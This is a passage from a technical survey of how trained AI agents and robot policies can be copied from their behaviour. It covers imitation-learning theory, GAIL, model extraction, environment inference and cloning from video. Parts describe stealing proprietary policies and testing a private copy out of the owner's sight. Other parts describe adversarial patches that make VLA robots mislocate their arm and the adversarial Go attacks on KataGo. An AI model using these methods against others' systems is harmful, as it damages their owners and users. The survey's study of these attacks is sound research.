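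DAgger needs query access because the copy's actions determine which states the copyist must query the original agent about. The copyist can query a board-game program by setting up a position, but querying a robot requires getting hold of one and recreating the scene around it. Someone who has only records or video can't use DAgger.

### How many runs are enough

For years the T² bound suggested that a copyist without query access would do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that the bound is too pessimistic under certain conditions when the copyist's training objective is the sum of logarithms from the courtyard example.

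The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. A copy and a deterministic original pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one chooses the actions. The copyist can therefore measure that chance on the original's own runs, and unfamiliar states are no longer a concern. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns, the copy's expected return falls short of the original's by at most R times the chance that they ever disagree.

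The remaining question is how quickly this chance falls as the records grow. Let n be the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of policies that the copyist's training could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in return ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend directly on the length of the run, T. Doubling the number of runs halves the bound. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, R stays at 1 however long the match lasts. If every step can earn a reward, R and the bound both grow in proportion to T, not T².

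The new result concerns how much data it takes to get a good copy, so it doesn't contradict the older one. The bound of 40 still holds for a copy with a known error rate of 0.001.

The van leaves 15 free cells on the grid, so a rule that assigns one of four moves to each cell can take 4¹⁵ forms, or about a billion. Returns run from −20, for a robot that never arrives within 20 moves, to 7, so R is 27. For 95% confidence, the formula gives a shortfall of at most about 5,300/n, where n is the number of recorded deliveries. The neighbour would therefore need about 5,300 deliveries to guarantee a shortfall of no more than one point. If the robot always starts from the depot and drives the same way, one delivery is enough to copy the route. The formula gives a much higher number because it has to cover the worst problem of its size. It shows how the need for data grows, but it doesn't predict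 how many runs a particular copyist will need.

The improvement depends on three conditions. First, the policies the copyist can train must include the original. The neighbour who can't see the battery gauge doesn't meet this condition, because no rule based on cells alone turns back exactly when the charge is low. When the best available copy still errs at some fixed rate per step, the penalty for length can return.

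The copyist must also use the same network at every step, so that a longer task doesn't give it more to learn. Nearly everyone does this in practice.

The last condition is that the original is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. If it acts partly at random, the guaranteed shortfall may shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The slowdown depends on how much the random choices affect the return. If a robot picks at random among three equally short routes on a day without the van, the randomness doesn't add to the copy's shortfall, because any mixture of the three earns 7. A robot whose random choices sometimes win and sometimes lose takes more runs to copy well.

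Foster and colleagues also cloned two agents trained by reinforcement learning, one that controlled a simulated walking figure called Walker2d and one that played the Atari game *BeamRider*. With rewards scaled to keep the original's total constant, the copies' shortfall in reward didn't grow with the length of the run, and in *BeamRider* it fell slightly. The shortfall did grow in a test where the agent had to close brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complicated original. In all these tests the copy had the same network design as the original. A real copyist would have to guess the design or use a network large enough to be safe.

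### Continuous actions

The robot on the grid has four moves, but a robot arm can apply a continuous range of forces at each joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows why the guarantees for discrete moves don't carry over to continuous ones.

Those guarantees count exact matches. If the original turns a wheel by 12.3 degrees and the copy turns it by 12.3001, the copy is almost perfect but still counts as a mismatch. A copy of a continuous policy generally mismatches at every step, so ε is 1 and a bound of εT² is useless. Rounding the angles would give a finite list of moves, but the rounding errors may then grow.

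They can grow very fast. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that look easy to control, in which the effect of any small push dies away exponentially. The original is smooth, meaning that its actions change gradually with the state, and it is deterministic. The copyist sees its runs but doesn't know the dynamics, the rule by which states and actions produce the next state. The theorem states that some such problems defeat every copy that is also smooth and deterministic. Its error in operation is at least proportional to

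1.05^T × (the error achievable on the original's own data),

up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. Using a different training algorithm doesn't help if the result is the same kind of policy.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own original. Each original keeps its own world stable but would destabilize the other, and the copyist can't tell from the recorded runs which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but wouldn't imitate either original. If the copy acts like one of the originals, it may be in the other's world, where each correction makes the next error larger.

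A copyist who knows the dynamics can avoid this problem by discarding policies that would be unstable. Another way is to predict a chunk of several actions and carry it out without reacting in between, which gives the naturally stable system time to damp the error. The proof also doesn't cover diffusion policies, which produce each action by starting from random noise and refining it. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random commands still eventually did better than every trained copy, because the system settles down unless something keeps steering it in the wrong direction.

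Varied data helps too, because simple cloning works if the original's recorded runs are spread widely enough over the possible states and the original itself keeps the system steady. An observer can see how a robot recovers when people jostle it in a crowd, but not when it follows the same clean path all day.

These results don't mean that every robot is hard to copy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that bad cases exist, but Foster and colleagues found no penalty for length in Walker2d, a simulated task with continuous actions. The exact-match theory can't explain that success, but it shows that an ordinary simulated task need not behave like the worst one.

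### Games and robots

Games meet most of the conditions of the favourable theory. The moves usually come from a finite list, a match record can store them exactly, and scoring by win or loss limits the return. The copyist can also often run the game and let the copy practise. The length of a game protects a policy less than the T² bound suggests. Chen and colleagues mention that one round of the Atari game *Pong* can take up to 10,000 actions. For a copy that errs once in 1,000 steps, the bound would then be 100,000, which is ten times the largest possible loss and so doesn't limit how badly the copy could play. Randomness protects a policy better, particularly in games such as poker, where a good player has to be unpredictable.

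How much a copyist's small errors matter depends on the robot's body. A stable machine, such as a slow wheeled carrier, tolerates them. For systems that may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that there are problems in which no copyist who only watches can avoid exponential growth in errors, whatever network they use. This is a concern for machines like a walking humanoid, which falls over unless its controller keeps correcting it. But the proof assumes that the copyist never practises. Someone who buys the same model of robot, or has a good simulator of it, is in a much stronger position.

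The design of robot policies also makes them easier to copy. Vision-language-action models already predict actions in chunks, which reduces compounding error, so a copyist who trains a model of the same type gets this benefit without having to plan for it.

### What stays hidden

Even a perfect log omits states that the original never visited, so a copy's behaviour in those states is a guess. It also omits inputs that the observer can't see, such as the battery gauge, and an owner may be able to use these hidden inputs to protect the policy from copying.

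The log also omits how the original rates the actions it didn't take. Many game agents estimate the return each possible action would lead to, called its value, and take the action with the highest value. On a day without the van, going east or north from the depot leads to the same return of 7. If the robot always goes east, the neighbour can't tell whether north would have been equally good or much worse. When a policy chooses actions at random, many visits to the same state do reveal how often it chooses each one. If it goes east in 90 visits out of 100, the probability of going east is probably near 0.9, but that doesn't tell the neighbour what return the policy expects from going east.

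The gap matters because a copyist can't tell which mistakes are serious. Plain cloning treats a harmless change of route and driving off the kerb as equally wrong. Foster and colleagues construct problems in which knowing the values reduces the data needed by an arbitrarily large factor if the copyist can also interact with the original. Adding the values to a fixed log doesn't bring the same benefit.

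### The reward and the training environment

Behaviour can reveal more than the policy. Chen and colleagues could often infer the family of training algorithm from a sequence of actions. An observer can also try to infer the reward through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the behaviour sensible.

Someone who recovered the delivery robot's reward could use it to train a new policy for a different courtyard, or for a robot with legs, where a clone of the old policy would be little use. But *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Suppose the neighbour sees the robot go east, east and north. A reward of −1 per move and 10 at the door fits this route, but so does −2 per move and 20 at the door, or −1 per move and 50 at the door. A reward of 0 for everything also fits, since it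 makes every route equally good.

The neighbour can still rule some rewards out. If the designer had subtracted 5 extra points for entering any cell in the southern row, the observed route would return −3, while the longer way round the north of the van would return 5. A robot that takes the southern route presumably doesn't face such a penalty. This assumes that the original robot is good at its job. If the neighbour watched the robot that always overshoots by one cell, they would wrongly conclude that its owner rewards it for visiting the eastern column.

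Pan and colleagues reversed the problem by assuming that the attacker knows the reward and wants to find the environment in which the agent trained. The idea came from an agent that had learned to cross a grid with obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, it still followed its old path around them. It had memorised the map, so its actions revealed the map to an observer.

For the main experiment, Pan and colleagues generated 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 cells and trained agents that sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attack begins with random candidate maps. For each map, the attacker trains a new agent and counts the states in which the new agent acts like the original. The program keeps the best maps, combines pairs of them into new candidates, flips a few cells at random, and repeats the process. They ran the search from eight starting points and kept the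 map with the highest score.

This recovered 95.83% of the cells on average, or about 47 out of 49. The figure needs some context, because guessing random maps and keeping the best-scoring one already recovered 68.55%. The attack also used a great deal of information:

- the original's full action probabilities, across the whole state space
- the reward function and the position of the goal
- the possible states and actions, and where runs begin
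- the outer walls and the rules of the floor plans, such as walls one cell thick and no sealed-off rooms.

Even query access yields only the chosen action, not the probabilities the attack used. A copyist with query access could estimate them by repeating each state, but the attack counted two policies as matching only if their probabilities differed by less than 0.02, and that precision could take around 2,000 repeats per state. With agents that revealed only their chosen action, the recovery rate was 89.55%, against 61.31% for random guessing. These agents had learned by a different algorithm, so the missing probabilities may not explain all of the difference from agents that revealed them. A neighbour watching from a window gets much less information than either version of the attack requires.

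In a second set of experiments, Pan and colleagues tried to identify the body or surroundings in which an agent had trained, from a short list of candidates. They trained sample agents under every candidate, ran each agent under all the others, and trained a classifier to identify the original candidate from the pattern of scores. It picked the right one of six versions of a hopping robot 81.3% of the time (chance would be about 17%) and the right one of five road surfaces in a racing simulator 94.3% of the time (chance would be 20%). The attacker has to run the original agent in every candidate environment, not just watch it in its usual one.

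Both attacks exploit agents that fit one environment too closely. Pan and colleagues infer from their results that recovering a floor plan would be almost impossible if the agent had learned to navigate any building, but they did not test this. By the same reasoning, Figure's walking controller, which trained on thousands of simulated bodies at once, should reveal little about any one of them.

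## Copying an agent from its recorded states and actions

Researchers who copy trained agents have mostly worked with small simulated tasks, especially Cart-Pole. In this task, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. Each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1. Training an agent for this takes little time on an ordinary computer, so there is no need to steal one. The short training time also lets researchers train hundreds of originals and copies and compare them.

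### Copies for finding disturbances

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) wanted to make Cart-Pole agents fail by tampering with their observations. Their attacker has a replica of the environment and watches the original agent without interfering, recording the state, action, next state and reward at every step. The logs held 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps, equivalent to ten, five or two full runs of 500 steps.

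The original agents came from three training algorithms. DQN produces agents that take the action with the highest value. A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly, guided by a second network's estimates of the return.

To make the copies, Behzadan and Hsu used a method called deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The copy learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, and one part of its training objective pushes the recorded action to the top. The penalty for each recorded step is

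max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, recorded action),

where the margin is 0 for the recorded action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the original pushed left, and the copy currently values left at 5.0 and right at 4.6. The bracket for right comes to 5.4, so the penalty is 0.4. It reaches zero once left leads by at least 0.8. Other parts of the objective use the recorded rewards to keep the values consistent with the returns. After 5,000 updates on the log, the copy practises in the replica environment and learns from its own steps as well as the recorded ones.

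In one experiment, another agent learned when to interfere with the original. At each step it could leave the original's observation alone or alter it so that the original took the action the copy rated worst. It made an average of 6 to 11 alterations per run, which reduced the originals' scores by 478 to 491 points out of a possible 500. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every alteration had its intended effect, which removes much of the difficulty. They also concluded that attacks become less efficient with fewer observations. The damage fell slightly for all three algorithms, but against A2C and PPO the attacker made fewer alterations with the 1,000-step log than with the 5,000-step one. A few wrong pushes in a row are enough to topple the pole, so the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of the copies.

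The other experiment tested the copies more directly, by using them to attack the originals with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network choose a different action. A standard way to find one is to calculate how each number in the input affects the network's choice, then shift every number slightly in the direction that pushes the network away from that choice. This calculation requires the network's weights, and the attacker has only the copy's. Behzadan and Hsu calculated these changes on the copies, applied them to the originals' inputs, and counted how often the originals' actions changed too.

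| Original's algorithm | Copy from 5,000 steps | Copy from 2,500 steps | Copy from 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 | 78.19 | 3.30 |
| A2C | 156.44 | 151.47 | 21.58 |
| PPO | 173.94 | 112.96 | 74.71 |

The figures are average successes per 500-step run. For DQN, the success rate falls from about 35% of steps to less than 1% as the log shrinks from 5,000 steps to 1,000.

That drop suggests the log matters, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with agents trained without it. An earlier study that Behzadan and Hsu cite found that adversarial examples transfer between agents trained separately in the same environment, so some of the 175 successes might have occurred without any copying. The table also gives the number of successes but not the number of attempts, and a poor copy may have yielded fewer changes to try. Behzadan and Hsu don't report how often the copies' actions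 matched the originals', and they stopped training before the copies had converged on a good policy.

Their copyist had the rewards and a replica of the environment, which are enough to train a new Cart-Pole agent from scratch. The log added only information about how this particular agent behaves.

### Identifying the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues trained the copy on a log that didn't include rewards. Their attack first identifies the owner's training algorithm so that the attacker can use the same one.

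They considered five algorithms: DQN, A2C, PPO, and ACER and ACKTR, which are related to A2C and PPO. For each algorithm, they collected 50 trained agents whose reward passed a threshold and recorded 50 sequences of up to 200 actions from each agent. This gave 12,500 labelled sequences for Cart-Pole, and they repeated the process for the video game *Pong*. They then trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, to identify the algorithm from the actions alone.

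On Cart-Pole, the recurrent classifier identified the agent's training algorithm correctly 82.4% of the time on average, against 20% for guessing. It was right for 99% of PPO agents and 95% of DQN agents, but only 54% of ACER agents. A plain network without memory was right 60% of the time, and two older kinds of classifier stayed below 50%, so the order of the actions carries information about the algorithm. In *Pong*, which has six actions, the recurrent classifier did better still. Chen and colleagues looked for the moves that most influenced its answers and found that moving up early in a sequence pointed to A2C, while moving down pointed to ACKTR.

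The 82.4% accuracy probably somewhat overstates how well the classifier would work on new agents. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to training and 20% to testing. With 50 sequences from every agent, nearly every agent must have appeared in both parts, so the classifier could have learned to recognise individual agents. They partly addressed this problem by running the same classifier on new agents trained with different settings. Accuracy was 78% to 80% after changes to the learning rate or the length of training, and 71.6% after adding a layer to the agents' networks. Those figures are a better guide to how the method would work on someone else's agent, provided it was trained with one of the five algorithms. The classifier cannot give a correct answer when the original agent combines several models.

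### Generative adversarial imitation learning

To train the copy, Chen and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016. It trains two networks together. One is the copy. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a given pair of state and action came from the original and not from the copy. The training loop works like this:

1. Run the copy in the environment and record its states and actions.
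2. Train the discriminator on a mixture of the original's records and the copy's, so that it gets better at distinguishing them.
3. Use the discriminator's score as the reward for each of the copy's steps, and improve the copy by reinforcement learning.
4. Return to step 1 with the improved copy.

In its usual form, the discriminator's objective is to maximise

E_original[log D(s, a)] + E_copy[log(1 − D(s, a))],

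where each E is an average over one policy's recorded pairs. Suppose the delivery robot always goes east from the depot, while an untrained copy picks each of the four directions a quarter of the time. If both have visited the depot equally often, the best estimate for going east is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and for going north it is 0. Going east therefore earns the copy more reward. Once the copy always goes east as well, the score for that move settles at 0.5, which means that the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

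Behaviour cloning trains the copy only on states in the log, while GAIL lets the copy act and learn from the results. If the copy wanders to (1,2), where the original never goes, every action there scores close to 0. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, so the copy learns to avoid the move that led there. This reduces compounding error, and unlike DAgger, GAIL doesn't need to ask the original what it would do in the unfamiliar cell. However, the copy needs an environment to practise in. Many games already provide one, but a robot needs a good simulator or a lot of time on a real machine.

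### How close the Cart-Pole copies came

Chen and colleagues report 100% accuracy and 97% fidelity "for various tasks and algorithms". But their imitation results cover only Cart-Pole, where they evaluated the performance and behaviour of copies trained by PPO or DQN.

Each condition had 30 copies. Copies often reached the original's score when trained with the same algorithm, but rarely when trained with a different one. In one series of attempts where the original and the copies all used PPO, the first copy scored lower than the original and the second matched it. When PPO copies imitated an ACER original, none reached its score.

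The 100% is partly a result of the procedure, which scores each copy and starts again if the score is lower than the original's. This is sensible, but it means the figure describes the copy that was kept, not a typical one. The copyist also still needs the reward to score the finished copies.

Chen and colleagues did not compare GAIL with plain behaviour cloning, which uses no reinforcement-learning algorithm and so wouldn't require guessing which one the owner used. Cloning might have worked just as well on a task where a good original agent keeps the pole near upright and rarely leaves familiar states.

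To measure fidelity, the study gave the original and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action frequencies. With PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states. Because two samples from the same stochastic policy differ by chance, the study also compared the original with itself, and the resulting curve looked much the same as the copy's. Agents trained separately with the same algorithm diverged far more from the original. This last comparison is the best part of the study because it shows that the copy had acquired the original's particular habits, not just those of any PPO agent that can balance a pole.

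A threshold of 0.05 is not very strict, however. If the original pushes left 90% of the time in some state and the copy does so 75% of the time, the paper's formula gives a divergence of about 0.04. The 97% therefore doesn't mean the two policies chose the same action 97% of the time.

### What the copyist saves

Before imitating anything, a copyist using this method trains 250 agents on the task to build the classifier. The imitation itself then takes about as much work as training another agent. Chen and colleagues answer that the classifier only has to be built once and can be reused on any number of targets. That's true for targets on the same task, but they trained a new set of agents for *Pong*, and a third game would presumably need another set.

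A more basic difficulty is that the attack gives the copyist something new only if they want this particular original's behaviour. They keep only agents that pass the reward threshold, so if they just want a good Cart-Pole player, they can stop after the first stage, when they already have up to 250.

Copying an agent for its performance makes more sense when the copyist can skip work the owner had to do, such as a long search for the right reward or collecting thousands of hours of demonstrations. The Cart-Pole experiments can't measure how much work this saves, because Cart-Pole has a simple, well-known reward and needs no demonstrations.

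### Working backwards from the reward

Someone who knows a lot about how an agent was made can copy it from a very short log of its states and actions. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) considers an attacker who wants to predict what an industrial controller will do next. The attacker knows the design of the controller's network and knows approximately what its reward is and how the physical system it controls behaves.

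Sajid and colleagues assume that the owner's training stopped at a peak in the average return, where no small change to the weights would raise it further. There may be many peaks, and which one training reached depends on chance and on settings the attacker doesn't know. The attacker therefore tries to list all the peaks before watching the controller.

The attacker lays a grid over the possible weights and estimates the return at each grid point. Raising a single weight by 0.05 and estimating again gives the slope in that direction. A regression model then predicts the slopes between the grid points, and a solver searches for every set of weights where all the slopes are close to zero. Each set defines a complete candidate network. The proof guarantees that at least one candidate will act within a chosen tolerance of the original in every state, provided the attacker's errors stay within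 known limits.

The attacker uses the log only at this stage, running every candidate on each recorded state and discarding those whose action differs from the original's by more than the tolerance.

Sajid and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. For a pendulum that the controller has to hold upright, they found 2,047 candidates. They then ran the test from 25 starting positions, and observing 150 steps each time left between 1 and 13 candidates, with an average of 4.24. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, an average of 6.13 of the 9,136 candidates remained. The tolerance for the car was looser, at 0.55. In the usual version of this task, the acceleration command ranges from −1 to 1, so a remaining candidate could be wrong by more than a quarter of the range.

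A short log may not rule out every bad candidate. In a run with the car, one survivor, candidate 3599, stayed within the tolerance for all 150 recorded steps but exceeded it when the researchers tested the candidate on states from across the whole range. An attacker with only the log could not have told it apart from the two good candidates that also survived.

The larger obstacle is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of weights. The pendulum's network had 11 weights, so a grid with just two values per weight has 2,048 points. A Cart-Pole policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, like most of those that Chen and colleagues copied, has about 4,600 weights. For that policy, even a grid this coarse would have a number of points over 1,300 digits long. The method may suit small controllers in industrial equipment, but it can't scale to a robot policy with billions of weights.

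### Copying without the environment

*Stealthy Imitation* (2024) deals with the opposite case, in which the copyist can query the original but has no access to its environment, no record of its normal operation, and no knowledge of what range of inputs it expects. Someone who gets hold of a sealed control unit could be in this position, able to feed numbers into it without knowing what its sensors measure.

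Choosing inputs at random works badly here. For example, a unit that balances a pole might push gently or firmly depending on the angle while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright, but always push as hard as it can beyond that. A copyist who doesn't know that the input is an angle might try numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Only about 1.2% of those queries would fall in the range that matters. The copy would match the original on nearly all the others but still drop the pole.

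The attack makes use of this pattern. *Stealthy Imitation* reports that a policy is harder to imitate when the queries follow the same distribution as the states it meets in operation. This fits the imaginary unit, whose response is simple outside its working range and complicated inside it. Difficulty can thus tell the copyist where to look. In outline, the loop goes as follows:

1. Guess a distribution for the inputs, draw queries from it, and record the original's actions.
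2. Train a copy on these pairs.
3. Fit a reward model, which scores inputs according to how hard the original is to imitate there.
4. Shift the distribution towards inputs with high scores, and return to step 1.

Once the distribution stops changing, the attacker trains a final copy on queries drawn from it. The attack therefore approximates the conditions the original agent works in before it recovers the agent's policy.

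*Stealthy Imitation* tested its attack on several simulated control tasks with many input dimensions. The attack consistently did better than earlier ones that also start without data, which the researchers had adapted from classifiers to policies. Those earlier attacks are fairly weak baselines because they weren't designed for inputs of unknown range. The paper also proposes a countermeasure that weakens the attack considerably.

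The attack's assumptions fit most robots and games poorly. Someone who can watch the machine work can record the states it meets, and so doesn't need the loop. The attack also requires a connection to the policy's inputs, to send thousands of arbitrary sensor readings, which someone who is only watching doesn't have. It matters most where the policy runs as a service or in a detachable unit, and where its owner hoped that keeping the rest of the system secret would be enough to protect it.

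### Vision-language-action models

No experiment published by early October 2026 appears to have extracted a vision-language-action model, or any other large robot policy, from its behaviour. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 58 attack records, gathered up to mid-August, under twelve attack surfaces, from the supply chain to motor control. None of the twelve is model extraction. This is weak evidence on its own, because the paper defines an attack surface as the earliest point at which an attacker can make part of the system untrustworthy. Someone who only records a robot corrupts nothing, so recording doesn't fit naturally under any attack surface.

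Research on neighbouring problems suggests that people do expect the theft of such policies. Gong and colleagues cite 2026 work on membership inference against VLAs, which tries to establish whether particular data was in a model's training set. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is about infringers who obtain a released model and train it further, so they start with its weights. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) comes closer to copying from behaviour. It considers a rival service that reuses a provider's policy to avoid training its own, and it mentions behaviour cloning on the policy's ordinary outputs. (World-action models, the other kind in its title, first predict how the scene will change and then infer the action that would produce the change.)

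Cloning a VLA for a single job would probably work. Developers need only tens to hundreds of demonstrations to adapt such a model to a new robot, and a robot that packs one order a minute completes 480 orders in an eight-hour shift. A customer who can read the robot's camera images, joint positions and commands could train an openly available VLA on those 480 runs, using the same method as the developer. Unlike someone copying the Cart-Pole agent, this customer would save real work, because the original policy took operators' time and failed attempts to develop.

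It is unknown how good the copy would be. A log of one warehouse job contains little information about what the original can do with other objects and instructions, and the copy could succeed at packing without having learned any of those other abilities.

### Uses of a copy

The simplest use of a copy is to run it in place of the original. A warehouse could stop paying for its supplier's policy and run a clone on the same robot arms. A firm could also sell the clone to others, but would risk being found out. Owners can't rely on a watermark to detect copies, since Chen and colleagues found that their copies of watermarked Cart-Pole agents performed normally but had lost the watermark.

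In games, a copy also makes cheating easier. If a publisher offers a strong agent as an opponent but doesn't let players consult it during ranked matches, a player with a private copy could use it to choose every move without the publisher seeing. Someone due to play against the agent might also want a copy to prepare. In poker, a copy that bluffs as often as the agent does in each situation would be more useful for this than one that plays slightly better but bluffs differently.

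Finding an agent's weaknesses also requires a faithful copy. An attacker who experiments on the original may have to pay for each attempt, and the owner may notice a long series of strange ones. Attempts on a private copy are free, and the owner can't see them. Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Pong* by crafting adversarial examples on one agent and trying them on another. The examples worked more often when the two agents came from the same family of training algorithms, although PPO agents resisted better than the rest. Because the experiment compared families, it is clearer evidence for the value of knowing the algorithm than for the value of having a copy.

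An attacker doesn't always need a faithful copy of a robot policy. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) used the open model OpenVLA as a stand-in to develop visual patches that make a policy mislocate its own arm. The patches caused an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 other policies, none of which had to be extracted first, compared with roughly 18% to 21% for the best earlier methods. They work because VLAs of different designs locate the arm in the image before planning a movement. An attacker can look for a weakness shared by a class of robots in any member of that class, so a copy is worth making only to find weaknesses specific to one policy.

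### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of a serious weakness in a very strong agent comes from the board game Go. From 2022 onwards, researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human. These opponents were poor players by ordinary standards, but they won most of their games against KataGo. They steered the game towards a rare kind of position in which KataGo treated a large ring of its stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Human players learned the trick and won with it unaided. It also worked, less reliably, on other strong Go programs that the opponents had never trained against.

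Several attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and researchers repeatedly trained the program against its latest attacker. Retraining made programs more resistant to the attacks they were trained against, but newly trained opponents still beat them. Researchers also replaced the network with one of a different design, but this did not remove the weakness.

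KataGo's files are public, so the researchers didn't have to copy it. They could run it on their own computers for as many games as they liked and use its network to predict its replies. An attacker couldn't do either with a private program, but could use a copy of it for both.

It is less certain that the copy would have the same blind spot. The losing positions hardly ever arise in normal play, so a copy trained on ordinary games might defend correctly where the original fails. In Go, a copy would probably share the weakness anyway, because it is widespread among separately trained programs. To reproduce a flaw that only one agent has, the attacker would need records of that agent in the unusual positions. Getting them means playing strange games against the original, which gives up some of the secrecy that made a copy attractive. Confirming a weakness takes much less contact with the original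 than finding one, so an attacker could search through millions of games against the copy and then try the few most promising lines on the real program.

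## Copying an agent from video alone

Most people who see an agent have no record of its actions. To clone it from video, they first have to infer its actions from what changed between frames. For example, when a video shows the delivery robot at (1,1) and a moment later at (2,1), the neighbour writes down "east" because no other move connects those two cells.

An inverse dynamics model takes two successive states and gives the probability of each action that could have led from the first to the second, written P(a | s_t, s_{t+1}). On the grid, the rules of movement are enough to build this model. In a video game or on a robot, the copyist has to train it on some examples where the actions are known.

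### Practising before watching

One source of such examples is the copyist's own practice. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, used this procedure:

1. Let an untrained agent act at random in the environment, and record each state, action and next state.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on these records.
3. Take a recording of the original's states, and use the model to fill in the most probable action at each step.
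4. Train the copy on the completed pairs by behaviour cloning.

An agent practicing at random rarely reaches the states where an expert spends its time. An extended version of the method therefore runs the trained copy for a while, adds its steps to the practice records and repeats the process.

The experiment copied agents trained by reinforcement learning, without access to their actions. On Cart-Pole, 1,000 random steps were enough for the copy to match the original's score. A simulated four-legged walker needed 500,000 random steps, and the copy came close to the score of GAIL, which had access to the actions. When the task was to drive a car out of a valley, the copy did worse than methods that had access to the actions.

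These copies had two advantages that a person with a camera lacks. Torabi and colleagues gave them exact state values from the simulator, such as joint angles, whereas film would give only pixels. Each copy also had the same body as the original, so it learned from its own practice which actions produced the original's movements.

### Minecraft videos

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the idea to public video of the building game Minecraft. They replaced random practice with play by paid people, who reach far more of the game than a random agent does.

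The players' computers recorded every keypress and mouse movement alongside the video. The best inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings kept out of training. The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and cut it to about 70,000 by removing footage that came from other game modes or showed logos or players' faces. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video, and the team trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict those labels. Training the policy took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

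The labelling model needs much less data than the policy because it can use later frames. If a chest is open in the next frame, the player evidently clicked on it. The policy has to predict the click beforehand, so it must guess what the player wants. When trained on the same recordings, the labelling model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than direct cloning. In a smaller test, the benefit of extra labelled play levelled off after about 100 hours, and Baker and colleagues estimated that the labelled data they actually needed cost about $2,000.

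The clone learned to fell trees, swim, hunt and turn logs into planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables (the workbench needed for most tools) per hour of play, against 5.44 for the paid players. The system drew attention because one version could make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player over 20 minutes. That version succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. It had gone through a second round of cloning on videos of the early game, then about 1.3 million games of reinforcement learning with rewards for each item needed along the way. An agent that began the same reinforcement learning without the videos earned almost no reward, so making the pickaxe took both the videos and the reinforcement learning.

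### Controllers visible on screen

Some players put a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up, so the video also shows which actions they took. For *NitroGen*, a team led from the chip maker NVIDIA gathered 71,000 hours of these videos from 818 creators (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026).

Their software finds the on-screen controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then reads the buttons and joysticks. To train this network, the team drew controllers with known button states onto game footage, producing 8 million labelled frames. In tests against real recorded inputs, the network read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick position. The team dropped stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time, because a policy trained on all the footage was idle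 too often. That left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also masked the controller in the policy's training images, because otherwise the policy could have read the player's inputs from it.

A single policy trained on this material, with no tuning for individual games, completed between 38% and 62% of its test tasks, depending on the style of game and the kind of task. The tasks included winning a fight and reaching a certain place. The averages are rough because each game had only three tasks, with five attempts at each. The test software also paused the game while the network computed, so these scores don't show that the policy could play in real time.

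In another comparison, more informative about copying, Magne and colleagues held one game out of the training data, then trained two policies on that game, one from scratch and one starting from NitroGen.

| Footage of the held-out game | Trained from scratch | Started from NitroGen |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | 48.1% | 53.0% |
| 120 hours | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| 240 hours | 76.0% | 81.0% |

The figures are average task completion rates. Footage of the game itself mattered more than starting from NitroGen. In a second game, with 30 hours of footage, starting from NitroGen raised completion of combat tasks from 48.3% to 73.3%, but completion of tasks specific to that game rose only from 63.3% to 66.6%.

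A publisher that streams its agent's matches has no reason to show a controller on screen, but someone copying the agent could train an inverse dynamics model on labelled videos of people playing the same game, then use it to infer the agent's actions from the streams. Magne and colleagues didn't try this, but it is the Minecraft method with cheaper labels.

### Latent actions

It is also possible to begin without any labels. A latent action is a code that a network invents for whatever happened between two frames. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, trained two networks together to produce such codes. The inverse model sees the frames before and after a step and writes a code, z. The forward model sees only the earlier frames and the code, and has to predict the next frame. Training reduces the error

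‖predicted next frame − real next frame‖².

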